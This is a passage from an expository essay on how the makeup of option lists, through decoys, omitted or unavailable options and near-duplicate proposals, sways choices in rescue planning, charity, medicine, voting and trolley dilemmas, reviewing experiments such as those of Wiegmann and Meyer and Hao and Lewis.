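Writing options first works if the decoy influences the people who do it less than the people who don't. The writers' own plans should stay off the list in this test, because otherwise the two groups would differ in their menus as well as in whether they wrote first. Other groups could see an extreme plan instead of the decoy, or a menu with one plan preselected as the default.

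The test would need a fairly large sample. Huber and colleagues found an average gain of 9 points, which suggests a pull of around 18 points without writing. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 240 people in each of the four groups to show that writing removes the pull entirely, and about 970 in each to show that writing halves it.

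### Time, attachment and inexperience

In Qin and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote first took 711 seconds on average and the others took 575, though times varied so much that the difference could be chance. Interviews take far longer. Keeney's interviews at Seagate took about 12 hours, not counting the time spent merging lists. A rescue panel can't spend that long during a flood, but it could collect aims and possible plans beforehand.

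The sense of ownership that Qin and colleagues observed could make panel members more willing to question an official's list, but it could also make them defend a poor plan because they wrote it. Removing names from the merged list might help, and so might asking each member to argue for somebody else's plan.

*Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* confirmed that experience improves the quality of the options people write. It also found that prompting people with aims helps regardless of experience, and can sometimes substitute for it. But prompts can't supply technical knowledge, so a citizens' panel would still need a pilot to rule out plans that a helicopter couldn't fly.

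## Leaving a real alternative off the list

Once the panel's plans and the official's plans are on one list, somebody usually has to shorten it. If 30 people in 100 would have chosen a plan that gets cut, their second choices can decide the outcome. The panel is unlikely to object, because people who read a shortened list rarely notice what is missing.

### Why the gap is hard to see

The classic evidence comes from an experiment that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1978 and describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). Students saw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, including battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students did the same with three of the six named branches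 removed.

Students with the full tree put 7.8 of every 100 failures under "other", and 39 under starting problems, ignition problems and mischief. Students who saw a tree without those three branches should have put about 47 under "other". They put only about twice as many there as the first group did, and assigned the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, though they still adjusted too little.

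Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The missing causes may not come to mind, the labels may be vague enough for people to file a missing cause under a visible branch, or people may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Trusting the tree is reasonable if an honest expert drew it. According to support theory, a more general account, people judge an event more probable when its description spells out specific possibilities. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues studied this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* by giving physicians brief clinical cases.

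Estimating the causes of car trouble is different from choosing what to do, so these experiments apply to option lists only by analogy. Still, they give a reason to doubt that an "other (please specify)" line makes up for a missing option. People overlook many of their own options when they write lists unaided, and a list from an official or an AI adviser may make them feel they can stop looking.

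### A mild policy beside a strong one

Researchers asked 201 people whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could choose only between the tax and doing nothing. Others could also choose to enroll households in a renewable energy plan by default. This is a nudge, a policy that steers people without forcing them or charging them more. Support for the tax was 70 percent when the nudge was left off the list and 55 percent when it was included, even though people offered the nudge could choose both policies.

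The table gives results from this and later experiments. Some of them compared people who considered the nudge before or alongside the tax with people who gave their view on the tax before the nudge came up.

| Strong policy | Mild policy | Support for the strong policy alone or first | Support with the mild policy alongside or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Green energy default | 70% | 55% |
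| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | Green energy default | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | Retirement savings default | 44% | 44% |
| Higher social security tax | Retirement savings default | 59% | 43% |
| Carbon tax, judged by alumni of a policy school | Green energy default | 76% | 59% |

The retirement nudge left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have treated the green nudge as a substitute for the tax. Someone can do this consistently and without violating regularity. If they rank the nudge alone above the tax alone, and the tax above doing nothing, they will choose the tax only when the nudge is not offered.

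The substitution makes sense only if the nudge would cut emissions about as much as the tax. A tax would cut them far more, but people in the first experiment rated the two policies about equally effective. In a later experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first, a gap that could be due to chance. Support for the tax was 72 percent when the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and 73 percent when they instead added that the tax revenue could be used to lower other taxes. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

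Officials who favor the tax therefore have a motive to leave the nudge off the list, and those who oppose the tax have a motive to include it. Listing both policies with an estimate of what each would achieve is fairer than either tactic, and in this experiment the estimates did not reduce support for the tax.

### A second drug and a second hospital

Adding a second option can also make people more likely to do nothing. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, mailed Ontario family physicians a case about a patient with osteoarthritis, and 287 replied. The share who prescribed no new drug rose from 28 percent when one was available to 47 percent when two were. This violates regularity, because prescribing no new drug was possible in both cases. Redelmeier and Shafir thought that some physicians had trouble deciding between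 the two drugs and so prescribed neither.

They also asked members of Ontario's parliament about closing a hospital. According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, the legislators were more likely to choose not to close any hospital when the scenario named two candidates for closure instead of one. Only 41 legislators replied.

Later studies cast doubt on the result for physicians. In *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, Roswarski and Murray (2006) gave an osteoarthritis case to 192 physicians in Indiana. About the same share prescribed a drug when one was available (54.5 percent) as when two were (56 percent). Physicians who did not supervise students put off treatment more often with two drugs (63 percent) than with one (33 percent), but supervisors tended to put it off less often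 with two.

Altinger, Maher and colleagues found the reverse of the 1995 effect in a randomized trial with 402 American physicians (*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, 2025). Each physician judged two cases and could keep the existing plan or choose an alternative.

| Case | One alternative offered | Two or more offered |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain: add a new drug to a surgery referral | 57.5% chose it | 67.8% chose one |
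| Back pain: replace an opioid with a safer drug | 30.5% chose it | 56.4% chose one |
| Both cases together | 44.0% | 62.1% |

In the back pain case, the share of physicians who chose an alternative was 55, 59 and 55 percent with two, three and four alternatives listed. If they had picked at random, the share would have kept rising with each extra drug. The drugs were also very similar, so few physicians can have wanted one in particular. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians grouped the drugs together and that the number listed may have acted as an implicit recommendation. If so, the physicians were learning from the menu, which is reasonable only if whoever wrote it had a medical reason for listing several drugs.

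In the note *More options, more action*, Collins (2025), one of the trial's investigators, counts 622 citations of the 1995 paper, so drafters are likely to come across the older finding without the newer one. Together, the studies don't support a rule that adding a good option favors either the status quo or action.

### Letting people choose more than one

A list can also leave out combinations. If the flood panel must pick only one plan from a form, it can't send boats to the lower farms and a helicopter to the upper ones, even if the form lists both plans.

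Experiments on charitable giving suggest that limiting people to one charity can matter more than the length of the list. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave 2,248 people in Britain real money to keep or donate, in two rounds of 100 tokens, each round worth £1.25. People gave an average of 62.9 tokens when they saw five charities and 66.3 when they saw 40, a difference of about four pence. But they gave 59.6 tokens when they could choose only one charity and 78.5 when they could choose several.

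Soyer and Hogarth (2011), in *The size and distribution of donations*, had found a similar pattern in Spain. They told 505 people they might win 500 points, worth €50, and asked how much of it they would give to campaigns by the children's charity Unicef.

| Campaigns on the list | Average gift, one campaign only | Average gift, free to split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | – |
| 7 | 188 | 227 |
| 13 | 179 | 255 |

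In another of their experiments, the length of the list changed which charities received the money. Mercy Corps, which few people in Spain had heard of, received an average of 53 points on a list of three charities, 16 on a list of eight and nothing on a list of 16. Unicef received about 40 percent of all donations at every list length. A little-known option on a short list may get much of its support because better-known rivals are missing, so that support may not reflect a settled preference.

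### Showing an option that nobody can choose

Drafters sometimes mention an option only to say that it is unavailable, which can itself affect what people choose. In one experiment, 200 people imagined being asked to give £3 to a homeless shelter in the Filwood area of Bristol. Of those who heard only about Filwood, 22 percent would give. Others heard that the charity had a second shelter, in Hillfields, which could not take donations because of a computer problem, and 53 percent of them would give to Filwood. When both shelters could take donations, 36 percent would give, half of them to each shelter.

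A larger experiment asked 907 people about hypothetical donations to campaigns for an animal shelter and a homeless shelter. When only one campaign was listed, 41 percent said they would donate. This rose to 57 percent when people also read that the other campaign had already reached its goal, and to 60 percent when they read that a computer fault had closed it. People couldn't infer from a computer fault what other donors had done, so imitation can't fully explain the increase. The researchers suspect that people feel a gift achieves more when fewer causes can receive it, but their evidence is preliminary.

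Telling the flood panel that "the army's boats are not available" may therefore influence its choice. If the panel needs to know about the boats, the drafter can mention them in the background papers and test the list on two small groups, one with the remark and one without, to see whether the remark changes the choice.

### When the missing option decides the vote

Leaving an option off the list can determine the winner of a group decision even if every member has a fixed ranking and makes no mistake. Suppose 100 citizens vote on what to do after the flood. They could build a levee, move the village to higher ground, or restore a wetland upstream to absorb the water. The voters fall into three blocs.

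| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Levee | Move | Wetland |
| 33 | Move | Wetland | Levee |
| 32 | Wetland | Levee | Move |

If the official leaves the wetland off the list, the 32 citizens who wanted it vote for the levee, which beats moving by 67 to 33. If the official leaves off the levee, moving beats the wetland by 68 to 32. If the official leaves off moving, the wetland beats the levee by 65 to 35. Each option can win by about two to one, depending on which other option is omitted. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. The citizens would see only a decisive result, not that a different omission would have changed the winner.

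Adding an option can do similar damage if it is nearly the same as one already listed, as when the two evacuation roads split a majority and sheltering won. A second hospital proposed for closure could split the votes of legislators who want to close one. Closing nothing could then win without gaining any supporters. In the 1995 survey, by contrast, respondents became more likely to choose closing nothing. A real legislature could have both problems at once. Redelmeier suggested that competing proposals were one reason health care reform failed in the US Congress in 1994.

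The size of majority that near-duplicates can defeat is easy to work out. Let m be the share of voters who want some version of an option, and suppose that they divide evenly among k versions while everyone else backs one rival. The rival wins if

1 − m > m / k, which is the same as m < k / (k + 1).

A majority of almost two-thirds can therefore lose if its vote is split between two versions of an option, and a majority of almost three-quarters can lose if its vote is split among three. Voting first on whether to close a hospital and then on which one, as with evacuation and the roads, prevents this only if people who want to close one hospital would rather close the other than keep both open. If they wouldn't, the two closures are separate alternatives and shouldn't be merged.

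### Short lists and long ones

The case for a short list is that comparing options takes effort and time, and during a flood, delay can lead to deaths. In Yeganloo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw 40 charities found the choice harder than people who saw five, and regretted it slightly more. Soyer and Hogarth cite an experiment in which people were more likely to put off volunteering when they had more openings to choose from. On an Indonesian donation site that showed donors photographs and stories of people in need, donors gave most when they saw three people, less when they saw eight and least when they saw ten.

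But the evidence that long lists are generally harmful is weak. Yeganloo and colleagues cite a 2010 review of many experiments that found no harm on average, though the results varied widely. Donors in their own study were more satisfied after choosing from 40 charities than from five, even though the choice was harder. An overlong list is also easier to fix than an incomplete one, because people can tell when they are struggling with too many options but usually can't tell that a good one is missing.

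It therefore seems safer to keep every feasible option that a sizeable group would choose, and to simplify the list by merging near-duplicates or grouping similar plans under headings. To identify those options, the drafter can ask people what they would prefer to do before showing them a list. If the list is still too long, the drafter can cut some options and publish what was cut, with a reason for each.

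Holding several votes in a row also makes each choice simpler, but the order can decide the result. If the citizens first choose between the levee and moving, the levee wins and then loses to the wetland. Whichever pair they start with, the option held back for the second vote wins. Asking everyone to rank all the options before cutting any would reveal this cycle. The citizens would then need a rule for breaking it, which they should agree on before anyone sees the rankings.

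## Offering more than two courses of action in a life-and-death dilemma

Moral psychologists' favorite dilemmas usually offer only one way of saving people and the option of doing nothing. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can throw a switch that turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which kills him. The philosopher Philippa Foot described the first trolley case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed these two versions.

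Most people approve of throwing the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Philosophers often cite the disapproval of pushing as evidence against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. That evidence would be weaker if adding other ways of stopping the trolley changed people's minds about pushing.

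### Unger's case for longer lists

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, argued that people change their minds when options are added, and that their reaction to the shorter list is the mistaken one. In one of his dilemmas, an empty trolley is about to kill six people. The only way to save them is to send a very heavy man on remote-controlled roller skates into its path. Unger reports that most people call this terribly wrong. He then adds two more options.

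| Option | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | The six |
| Turn the trolley onto another track | Three people on that track |
| Derail it with a light trolley carrying two heavy passengers | The two passengers |
| Send the skater into its path | The skater |

According to Unger, most people who are given all four options approve of sending the skater. But people who see the two dilemmas side by side agree that sending him is morally the same in both, so the usual reaction to one of the dilemmas must be wrong.

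Unger argues that people respond this way because they sort the characters into groups. When the skater is the only other person in the story, the six seem to have a problem that has nothing to do with him, so using him seems unfair. The added people make him seem part of the same problem. The three are on the other branch of a switch that the trolley is approaching, and the two passengers are traveling on the same network of tracks. The skater resembles the passengers, since he is also heavy, on wheels and movable by remote control. Readers then see twelve people who share one problem, so they prefer the solution in which the fewest die. Unger also thinks the extra options help people disregard physical details with no moral importance, such as whether a victim was at rest before somebody moved him.

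Unger's Liberation Hypothesis is that the extra options free people to follow their basic values. Under the rival Fanaticism Hypothesis, the extra options make people so eager to reduce losses that they overlook a deeper rule against seriously harming the innocent. Unger offered two variants as evidence against the Fanaticism Hypothesis. In one, the skater loses only a foot in stopping the trolley. People still object to sending the skater in when it is the only way to intervene and approve when there are four options, though sacrificing a foot to save six lives is hardly fanatical. In the other, exactly one person suffers under each option, and the loss ranges from death if nobody intervenes to a foot if the skater is sent in. Most people still favor sending the skater, so they can't just be counting victims.

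A defender of the shorter list could accept the verdict about the foot, since a rule against using people might allow a small harm for a large benefit yet still forbid killing. Unger's evidence was also informal. He varied the order of the dilemmas, but as *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics* notes, the reactions he described came especially from his students. Kamm (1998), in *Grouping and the Imposition of Loss*, critically examined his use of several options. Her principle of secondary permissibility would not justify the shift, because the alternatives would kill people other than the skater.

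### A longer list with no change of mind

Wiegmann and Meyer (2015), in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, tested Unger's claim on people recruited online in Britain, first using Unger's own wording. Of the 84 people who saw the two-option version, 83 percent chose to send the skater, which left little room for an increase. Among people who saw all four options and chose either the skater or doing nothing, 91 percent chose the skater. The difference could easily be due to chance.

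Unger's wording may explain the high starting point, because each option ends with a count of the lives saved and taken. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment in which the odds that people would sacrifice one person to save five were nearly 20 times as high when the options spelled out every consequence.

For their second experiment, Wiegmann and Meyer wrote a new dilemma in which a runaway train is heading for nine railroad workers. The table shows how many people chose each option on each of three lists.

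| Option | Switch or nothing | Push or nothing | Six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a heavy worker off a bridge (1 dies) | – | 46 | 45 |
| Drop two workers through a trapdoor (2 die) | – | – | 8 |
| Send in a train carrying three workers (3 die) | – | – | 6 |
| Send in an empty train that hits others on its way (4 die) | – | – | 7 |
| Switch the train to a side track (5 die) | 80 | – | 5 |
| Do nothing (9 die) | 13 | 36 | 15 |
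| Total | 93 | 82 | 86 |

Wiegmann and Meyer left out everyone who chose one of the four middle options and compared pushing only with doing nothing. Pushing rose from 56 percent (46 of 82) with two options to 75 percent (45 of 60) with six, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The odds of pushing to doing nothing rose from about 1.3 to 3, so IIA fails. But among everyone who saw six options, 52 percent chose to push, slightly less than the 56 percent with two. The overall share also fell in the first experiment, from 83 to 75 percent. These overall shares fit poorly with the phrase "making people utilitarian by simply adding options" in the paper's subtitle.

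The counts for the switch show that nobody need have changed their mind about pushing. If everyone has a fixed ranking of the options, regularity must hold, so the share doing nothing can't be larger with six options than it was with only the switch as an alternative:

P(nothing | six options) ≤ P(nothing | switch or nothing) = 13/93 = 14 percent.

The observed share was 17 percent, and chance could explain the difference from 14. So doing nothing was bound to lose most of its 44 percent once the switch was an option. If pushing had kept its 56 percent, Wiegmann and Meyer's measure would have risen to 56/(56 + 14), or 80 percent, even if nobody's views had changed.

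The increase would come from people who would rather throw the switch than do nothing, but would rather do nothing than push. If the three groups were alike, at least 30 percent of each had both preferences, because 86 percent preferred the switch to doing nothing and 44 percent preferred doing nothing to pushing. With six options, 30 percent chose one of the middle four.

### Answers that carry over

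A third experiment gives better evidence that a longer list of options can change how people judge pushing itself. Wiegmann and Meyer showed 169 people both the footbridge dilemma and the six-option dilemma, in one order or the other.

| | Footbridge first | Six options first |
|---|---|---|
| Approved of pushing in the footbridge dilemma | 25 of 85 (29%) | 62 of 84 (74%) |
| Chose pushing from the six options | 40 of 85 (47%) | 60 of 84 (71%) |

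In the dilemma each group saw first, the share who chose pushing rose from 29 percent to 71 percent with six options, or to 83 percent if the middle options are again left out. An increase in the overall share would break regularity, but the question had also changed. Wiegmann and Meyer suspected that a forced choice between two listed options had inflated support for pushing, so this time they described pushing as the only way to save the workers and asked whether Carl, the employee in the story, should do it, yes or no. The earlier wording had produced 56 percent support, so much of the gap between 29 and 71 percent may come from the question. The six-option share had also risen, from 52 percent in the second experiment to 71 percent, although the dilemma was apparently the same. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

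The comparison between 29 and 74 percent avoids this problem because both groups answered the same yes-or-no question and differed only in whether they had already seen the six options. Fixed rankings can't explain the gap. People may have come to see pushing more favorably, or they may have wanted their second answer to match their first. Wiegmann and Meyer also found that the longer list had the stronger influence. People who saw the list first hardly changed their answers, while at least 15 of the 85 who started with the footbridge rejected pushing and then chose it from the six options.

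In one survey, 468 undergraduates in New Zealand judged only whether it was permissible to push the man. The options didn't compete, because a student could say yes to pushing while preferring a switch. With two options, 42 percent called pushing permissible. The share was reliably higher with a third option, a switch that would kill three people, and rose to a clear majority with five options. One of the five was to push the man while he was holding somebody else, killing both. This is worse than pushing him alone and may have acted as a decoy. The three-option list had no such option, so a decoy can't explain the whole increase.

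The same researchers also described the five acts as the decisions of five bystanders in different places and asked people to rate each one. Pushing the man did not receive the highest moral rating, so some people who accept pushing may still regard another act as better.

### A result in the opposite direction

Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011), in *Trolley problems in context*, asked 168 Northwestern University students to rate how much they approved of each option on one of five lists, using a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero. Five people would die if the bystander did nothing, and one would die if he pushed the man.

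| List | Students | Pushing | Switch | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or nothing | 43 | −0.70 | – | 0.19 |
| Switch that kills two, or nothing | 42 | – | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Switch that kills four, or nothing | 19 | – | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Push, switch that kills two, or nothing | 43 | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |
| Push, switch that kills four, or nothing | 21 | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |

With no switch, 26 percent of students approved of pushing. Approval was 12 percent when an added switch would kill two people and 38 percent when it would kill four. Shallow and colleagues interpret this as a similarity effect like those in consumer choice. A switch that kills two has nearly the same outcome as pushing, so it lowers approval of pushing. Doing nothing has nearly the same outcome as a switch that kills four, and consistent with this interpretation, approval of doing nothing fell from 0.19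 to −0.86.

The evidence about pushing is weak. Two of the groups had only about 20 students. The reliable difference is between the two three-option lists, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that neither differs reliably from the original footbridge dilemma. Overall, the gap between pushing and doing nothing depended on the list, a pattern that had a 0.05 probability of arising by chance on a two-tailed test. One version of the article gives 0.026 because it uses one-tailed tests, which make a result look stronger. The experiment therefore provides better support for the claim that the kind of switch matters than for the claim that adding a switch makes people dislike pushing.

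The switch lost much more support than pushing did. When the only alternative was doing nothing, 79 percent approved of using a switch that kills two, compared with 23 percent when pushing was also possible. Few of the students given all three options can have rejected the switch because pushing would save one more life, since only 12 percent of them approved of pushing. Most must have disapproved of both ways of saving the five, and 74 percent approved of doing nothing.

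Shallow and colleagues compare their result with a 2010 experiment by Huebner and Hauser, who added a second side track, also with one person on it, to the switch dilemma. Fewer people then chose to act. The Ontario physicians similarly prescribed less when they had two drugs to choose from.

### Why the experiments disagree

Shallow and colleagues had students rate the options, so the students could disapprove of all three, as they did on average when the switch would kill four. Wiegmann and Meyer had people choose one option, so they had to take the least bad, and with nine lives at stake they usually chose some form of intervention.

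The number of options may matter too. Unger had said that adding only the switch that kills three would not make people approve of sending the skater, and that people might need three middle options before they accepted pushing a man by hand. If he was right, Shallow and colleagues added too few options. But the New Zealand students became more accepting of pushing after just one switch was added, so one option is sometimes enough.

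The number of deaths under each option is a better explanation. In Shallow and colleagues' dilemma, throwing the switch killed two people, one more than pushing. In Wiegmann and Meyer's, throwing the ordinary switch led to four more deaths than pushing. The New Zealand switch killed three, halfway between the death tolls for pushing and doing nothing. Across these experiments, pushing fared worst when the alternative led to few extra deaths. The comparison is loose because the samples and questions also differed. Researchers could settle the matter by varying the number of middle options and their death tolls separately, and asking every participant for both a rating and a choice.

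### Judging two dilemmas together

Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, combined two dilemmas into one. On one track, a runaway boxcar threatens five workmen, and a switch would open a trapdoor and drop a large man in front of it. On another, a boxcar threatens three workmen, and a switch would divert it onto a side track with one man on it. There is time to use only one switch. Because the large man would fall through a trapdoor instead of being pushed, neither act involves physical contact. Some of the 300 participants saw both emergencies at once, and others saw only one.

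| Choice | Trapdoor only | Side track only | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the man to save five | 41% | – | 45% |
| Divert the boxcar to save three | – | 75.5% | 18% |
| Do nothing | 59% | 24.5% | 37% |

In the combined dilemma, four people die in total if the bystander drops the man, six if the bystander diverts the boxcar, and eight if the bystander does nothing. Barak-Corren and colleagues chose these numbers so that diverting would be equally far in outcome from the other two options, which should prevent a similarity effect. Diverting lost most of its support even though it was the middle option.

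People who are willing to drop the man have a good reason to stop diverting, since diverting now leaves five people to die whom they could have saved, but other people don't have this reason. If the separate answers reflected settled views, at least 34 percent of people would divert a boxcar but not drop a man. At least that many should therefore still divert when both emergencies happen at once, but only 18 percent of people did.

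Barak-Corren and colleagues think comparing the cases makes people look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives," which favors dropping the man, and "do no harm," which favors doing nothing, are both easy to state. To justify diverting, people need the subtler distinction between killing as a side effect and killing as a means, which few can explain. The participants therefore split into two groups, each more consistent than most people are when they see the dilemmas separately.

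A second experiment produced the same pattern whether the researchers asked what people *would* do or *should* do. The researchers also asked participants to suppose that their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 who had chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the boxcar. Many people who first chose not to harm anyone therefore did not then choose the less intentional form of harm.

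In a third experiment, people rated how moral the acts were. Those who saw one dilemma rated diverting 6.0 out of 10 on average and dropping the man 5.0. Those who compared the two acts directly rated dropping the man as more moral, but only by 0.45 on a scale that ran to 5 in each direction.

Adding a second emergency also puts more people in danger, so it is not quite the same as adding an option. The result is still relevant to Unger's argument, which relies on what people say when they see two cases together.

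### Which list to trust

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that extra options correct a mistake, because any added option should then move people toward saving the most lives. Adding a switch that kills two made pushing less acceptable than adding a switch that kills four. Seeing two emergencies together strengthened both the refusal to harm anyone and the wish to save more lives. Thomson proposed a version of the switch dilemma in which bystanders can also turn the trolley onto themselves. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 finding by Di Nucci that an option of self-sacrifice makes people much less willing to intervene. That shift may be reasonable, since people who would not die for five strangers may doubt that it is right to make someone else do so.

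People who saw the six options first kept their answer when they reached the footbridge. Unger could point to this, but a stable answer can still be wrong. He compares the changing reactions to an optical illusion, and illusions often persist after people know about them.

The opposite view is that longer lists distort people's judgment. Wiegmann and Meyer suggest several reasons a longer list could favor pushing. Death tolls are easier to compare than methods of killing, and a complicated list may make people think harder. People may also assume that the right answer is probably an intervention because most of the options are, and then find it hard to justify any but the one with the fewest deaths. That assumption would be a mistake, because whoever writes the list decides how many interventions to include. Researchers could test for it by adding several useless acts, such as shouting to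 workers who can't hear, and seeing whether support for pushing falls.

But the shorter list is a sound baseline for blaming the longer one only if answers to it are steady, and they vary widely. With no added options, the share of participants who accepted pushing was 26 percent among Shallow and colleagues' students, 42 percent in New Zealand, and either 29 or 56 percent in Wiegmann and Meyer's experiments, depending partly on how they asked.

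Wiegmann and Meyer observe that utilitarians will probably trust the longer list and their opponents the shorter one. Choosing a list that way would be circular if the purpose is to test utilitarianism. A more useful question is whether the added options give anyone a reason to change their answer. A utilitarian should favor pushing on both lists, and someone with an absolute rule against using people should reject it on both. Someone in between might accept pushing as a last resort, but would have less reason to once a switch could save the same people. None of these views justifies more support for pushing when options are added. If support really does rise, people have made a mistake about one of the lists, but the experiments can't show which.

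An actual decision is easier in one respect, because which options people can carry out is a matter of fact, and a list that omits any of them is incomplete. When Choi and colleagues added two alternatives to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, people chose one of the additions about 61 percent of the time. The number of people who accept a harmful plan over doing nothing is therefore a poor guide to how many would choose it from a full list. A drafter can ask separately whether each plan is permissible and which one people would choose, because their choice can change with the list even when their moral views don't.

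## Including an option that is plainly worse than another

One option in the New Zealand survey was to push two people off a bridge, which nobody has a reason to prefer to pushing the heavy man alone. Experiments with rescue plans, charity appeals, job candidates and a lake have all found that a dominated option, one plainly worse than another on the list, can change how people judge the others. A drafter who leaves such an option on a list because somebody proposed it and it seems harmless may therefore change those judgments.

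### One decoy in two positions

Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked students to imagine that a hurricane had destroyed most of the houses in a small town. The students had to choose among plan A, plan B and a decoy, which took one of two positions.

| Plan | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25 | 10.0 |
| B | 30% | 33 | 9.9 |
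| Decoy beside A | 40% | 22 | 8.8 |
| Decoy beside B | 25% | 33 | 8.25 |

The expected number saved is the chance of success multiplied by the number of people the plan would save, so for A it is 0.40 × 25 = 10. B's expected number is almost the same, so choosing between the two plans mostly means deciding whether to prefer a better chance of saving fewer people or a worse chance of saving more.

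The decoy beside A has the same chance of success as A but saves three fewer people, so A dominates it. B does not dominate it, because the decoy is more likely to succeed than B. The decoy beside B saves as many people as B but is less likely to succeed, so B dominates it and A does not. Moving the decoy therefore makes A the target on one list and B on the other.

Both are range decoys, because each is worse than its target only on the attribute where the target is already weak. A 35 percent chance of saving 25 people would be a frequency decoy for A, and a 30 percent chance of saving 30 people would be one for B. A 35 percent chance of saving 20 people would be a range-frequency decoy for A.

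Huber and colleagues had compared lists of two products with lists of three. Hao and Lewis always showed three plans, so that the number of options could not explain any difference in what people chose. They also gave both lists to the same people. Someone with a fixed ranking can't choose A from one list and B from the other, because both lists include A and B.

People also change their answers through carelessness, but careless switches should go in both directions equally often. Hao and Lewis therefore counted how often people chose the target on both lists and how often they chose the competitor on both. They divided the first count by the sum of the two:

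share of switches that follow the decoy = target switches / (target switches + competitor switches).

A share of 50 percent means that the decoy had no pull.

### Rescue plans and gambles

Hao and Lewis took their numbers from gambles that the psychologist Douglas Wedell used in 1991, such as a 40 percent chance of winning $25. They gave the gambles to 150 students at the University of Michigan and the rescue plans to 51 others. Each student answered ten pairs of questions. As a control, some lists had a decoy that was worse than both A and B, so it should not have favored either.

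| Share of switches that followed the decoy | Decoy worse on one attribute | Decoy worse on both | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedell's gambles | 75% | 74% | 45% |
| The same gambles, repeated | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| Rescue plans | 84% | 76% | 33% |

The decoys influenced choices even when lives were at stake. The effect may have been stronger than for money, but Hao and Lewis ran the two experiments at different times instead of assigning students at random. Most students chose the same plan on both lists. The article gives inconsistent figures for target switches, 11 to 14 percent of pairs in one place and 20 percent on average in another, so the shares in the table are a better guide.

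Some students may have treated the rescue plans as an arithmetic exercise, so Hao and Lewis then wrote dilemmas in which at least one attribute was usually not a number.

### Prisoners, pollution and boots

In one of the new dilemmas, a sheriff must release a prisoner from an overcrowded jail. The prisoners robbed people for different reasons, from buying medicine for a sick child to paying off a gambling debt, and differ in how likely they are to offend again. In another, someone must deliver medicine to a village, and the faster vehicles pollute more. To build a decoy from motives or levels of pollution, Hao and Lewis needed to know which ones people consider worse. They asked 57 students to compare the levels in pairs and kept the attributes that more than half ranked in the same order.

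The second experiment had 475 American participants, who saw the two versions of each dilemma a day apart. The third had 456, who saw both versions in one session, mixed with other questions. The table again gives the share of switches that followed the decoy.

| Dilemma | Second experiment: worse on one attribute | Worse on both | Third experiment: worse on one attribute | Worse on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
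| Rescue plan | 59% | 61% | 70% | 51% |
| Medicine: speed or pollution | 68% | 52% | 89% | 85% |
| Prisoner: motive or risk of reoffending | 63% | 71% | 54% | 52% |
| Prisoner: motive or victim's age | 54% | – | 61% | – |
| Unavoidable car crash: type or probability of injury | 79% | – | 62% | – |
| Laptop: price or treatment of workers | 43% | 40% | 93% | 88% |
| Boots: price or treatment of workers | 24% | 28% | 82% | 88% |

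The results for laptops and boots changed most. Hao and Lewis widened the price gaps for the third experiment because they suspected that the prices in the second had been so close that people decided only on the treatment of workers. Close prices would explain why the decoys had little effect at first, but not why about three-quarters of the switches for boots went against the decoy.

Across all dilemmas in the second experiment, decoys that were worse on one attribute produced target switches in 22 percent of pairs and competitor switches in 15 percent. For decoys that were worse on both attributes, each figure was 23 percent, so these decoys favored neither option overall. In the third experiment, target switches fell to about 10 percent and competitor switches to about 5 percent. People probably remembered their earlier answers, since both experiments showed a clear attraction effect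 the first time people saw a dilemma and none the second time. These rates may therefore understate how much a decoy influences someone who sees a list only once.

Before the third experiment, Hao and Lewis taught some participants what a dominated option is and warned them that some lists would contain one. The warning made no difference. People may have forgotten it during the long series of questions that followed, but a general warning at the top of a form is probably not enough protection.

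Because every list had three options, these experiments can't directly show whether a decoy raised a target's share above what it would have been without one. Regularity does set a limit, however. On a list of only A and B, the two shares add up to 100 percent, and a decoy should not raise either. So

P(A | decoy beside A) + P(B | decoy beside B) ≤ 100 percent.

According to the published rates for the third experiment, this sum was between 98 and 105 percent for decoys that were worse on one attribute, so it is unclear whether regularity failed.

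### One person's decoy is another's first choice

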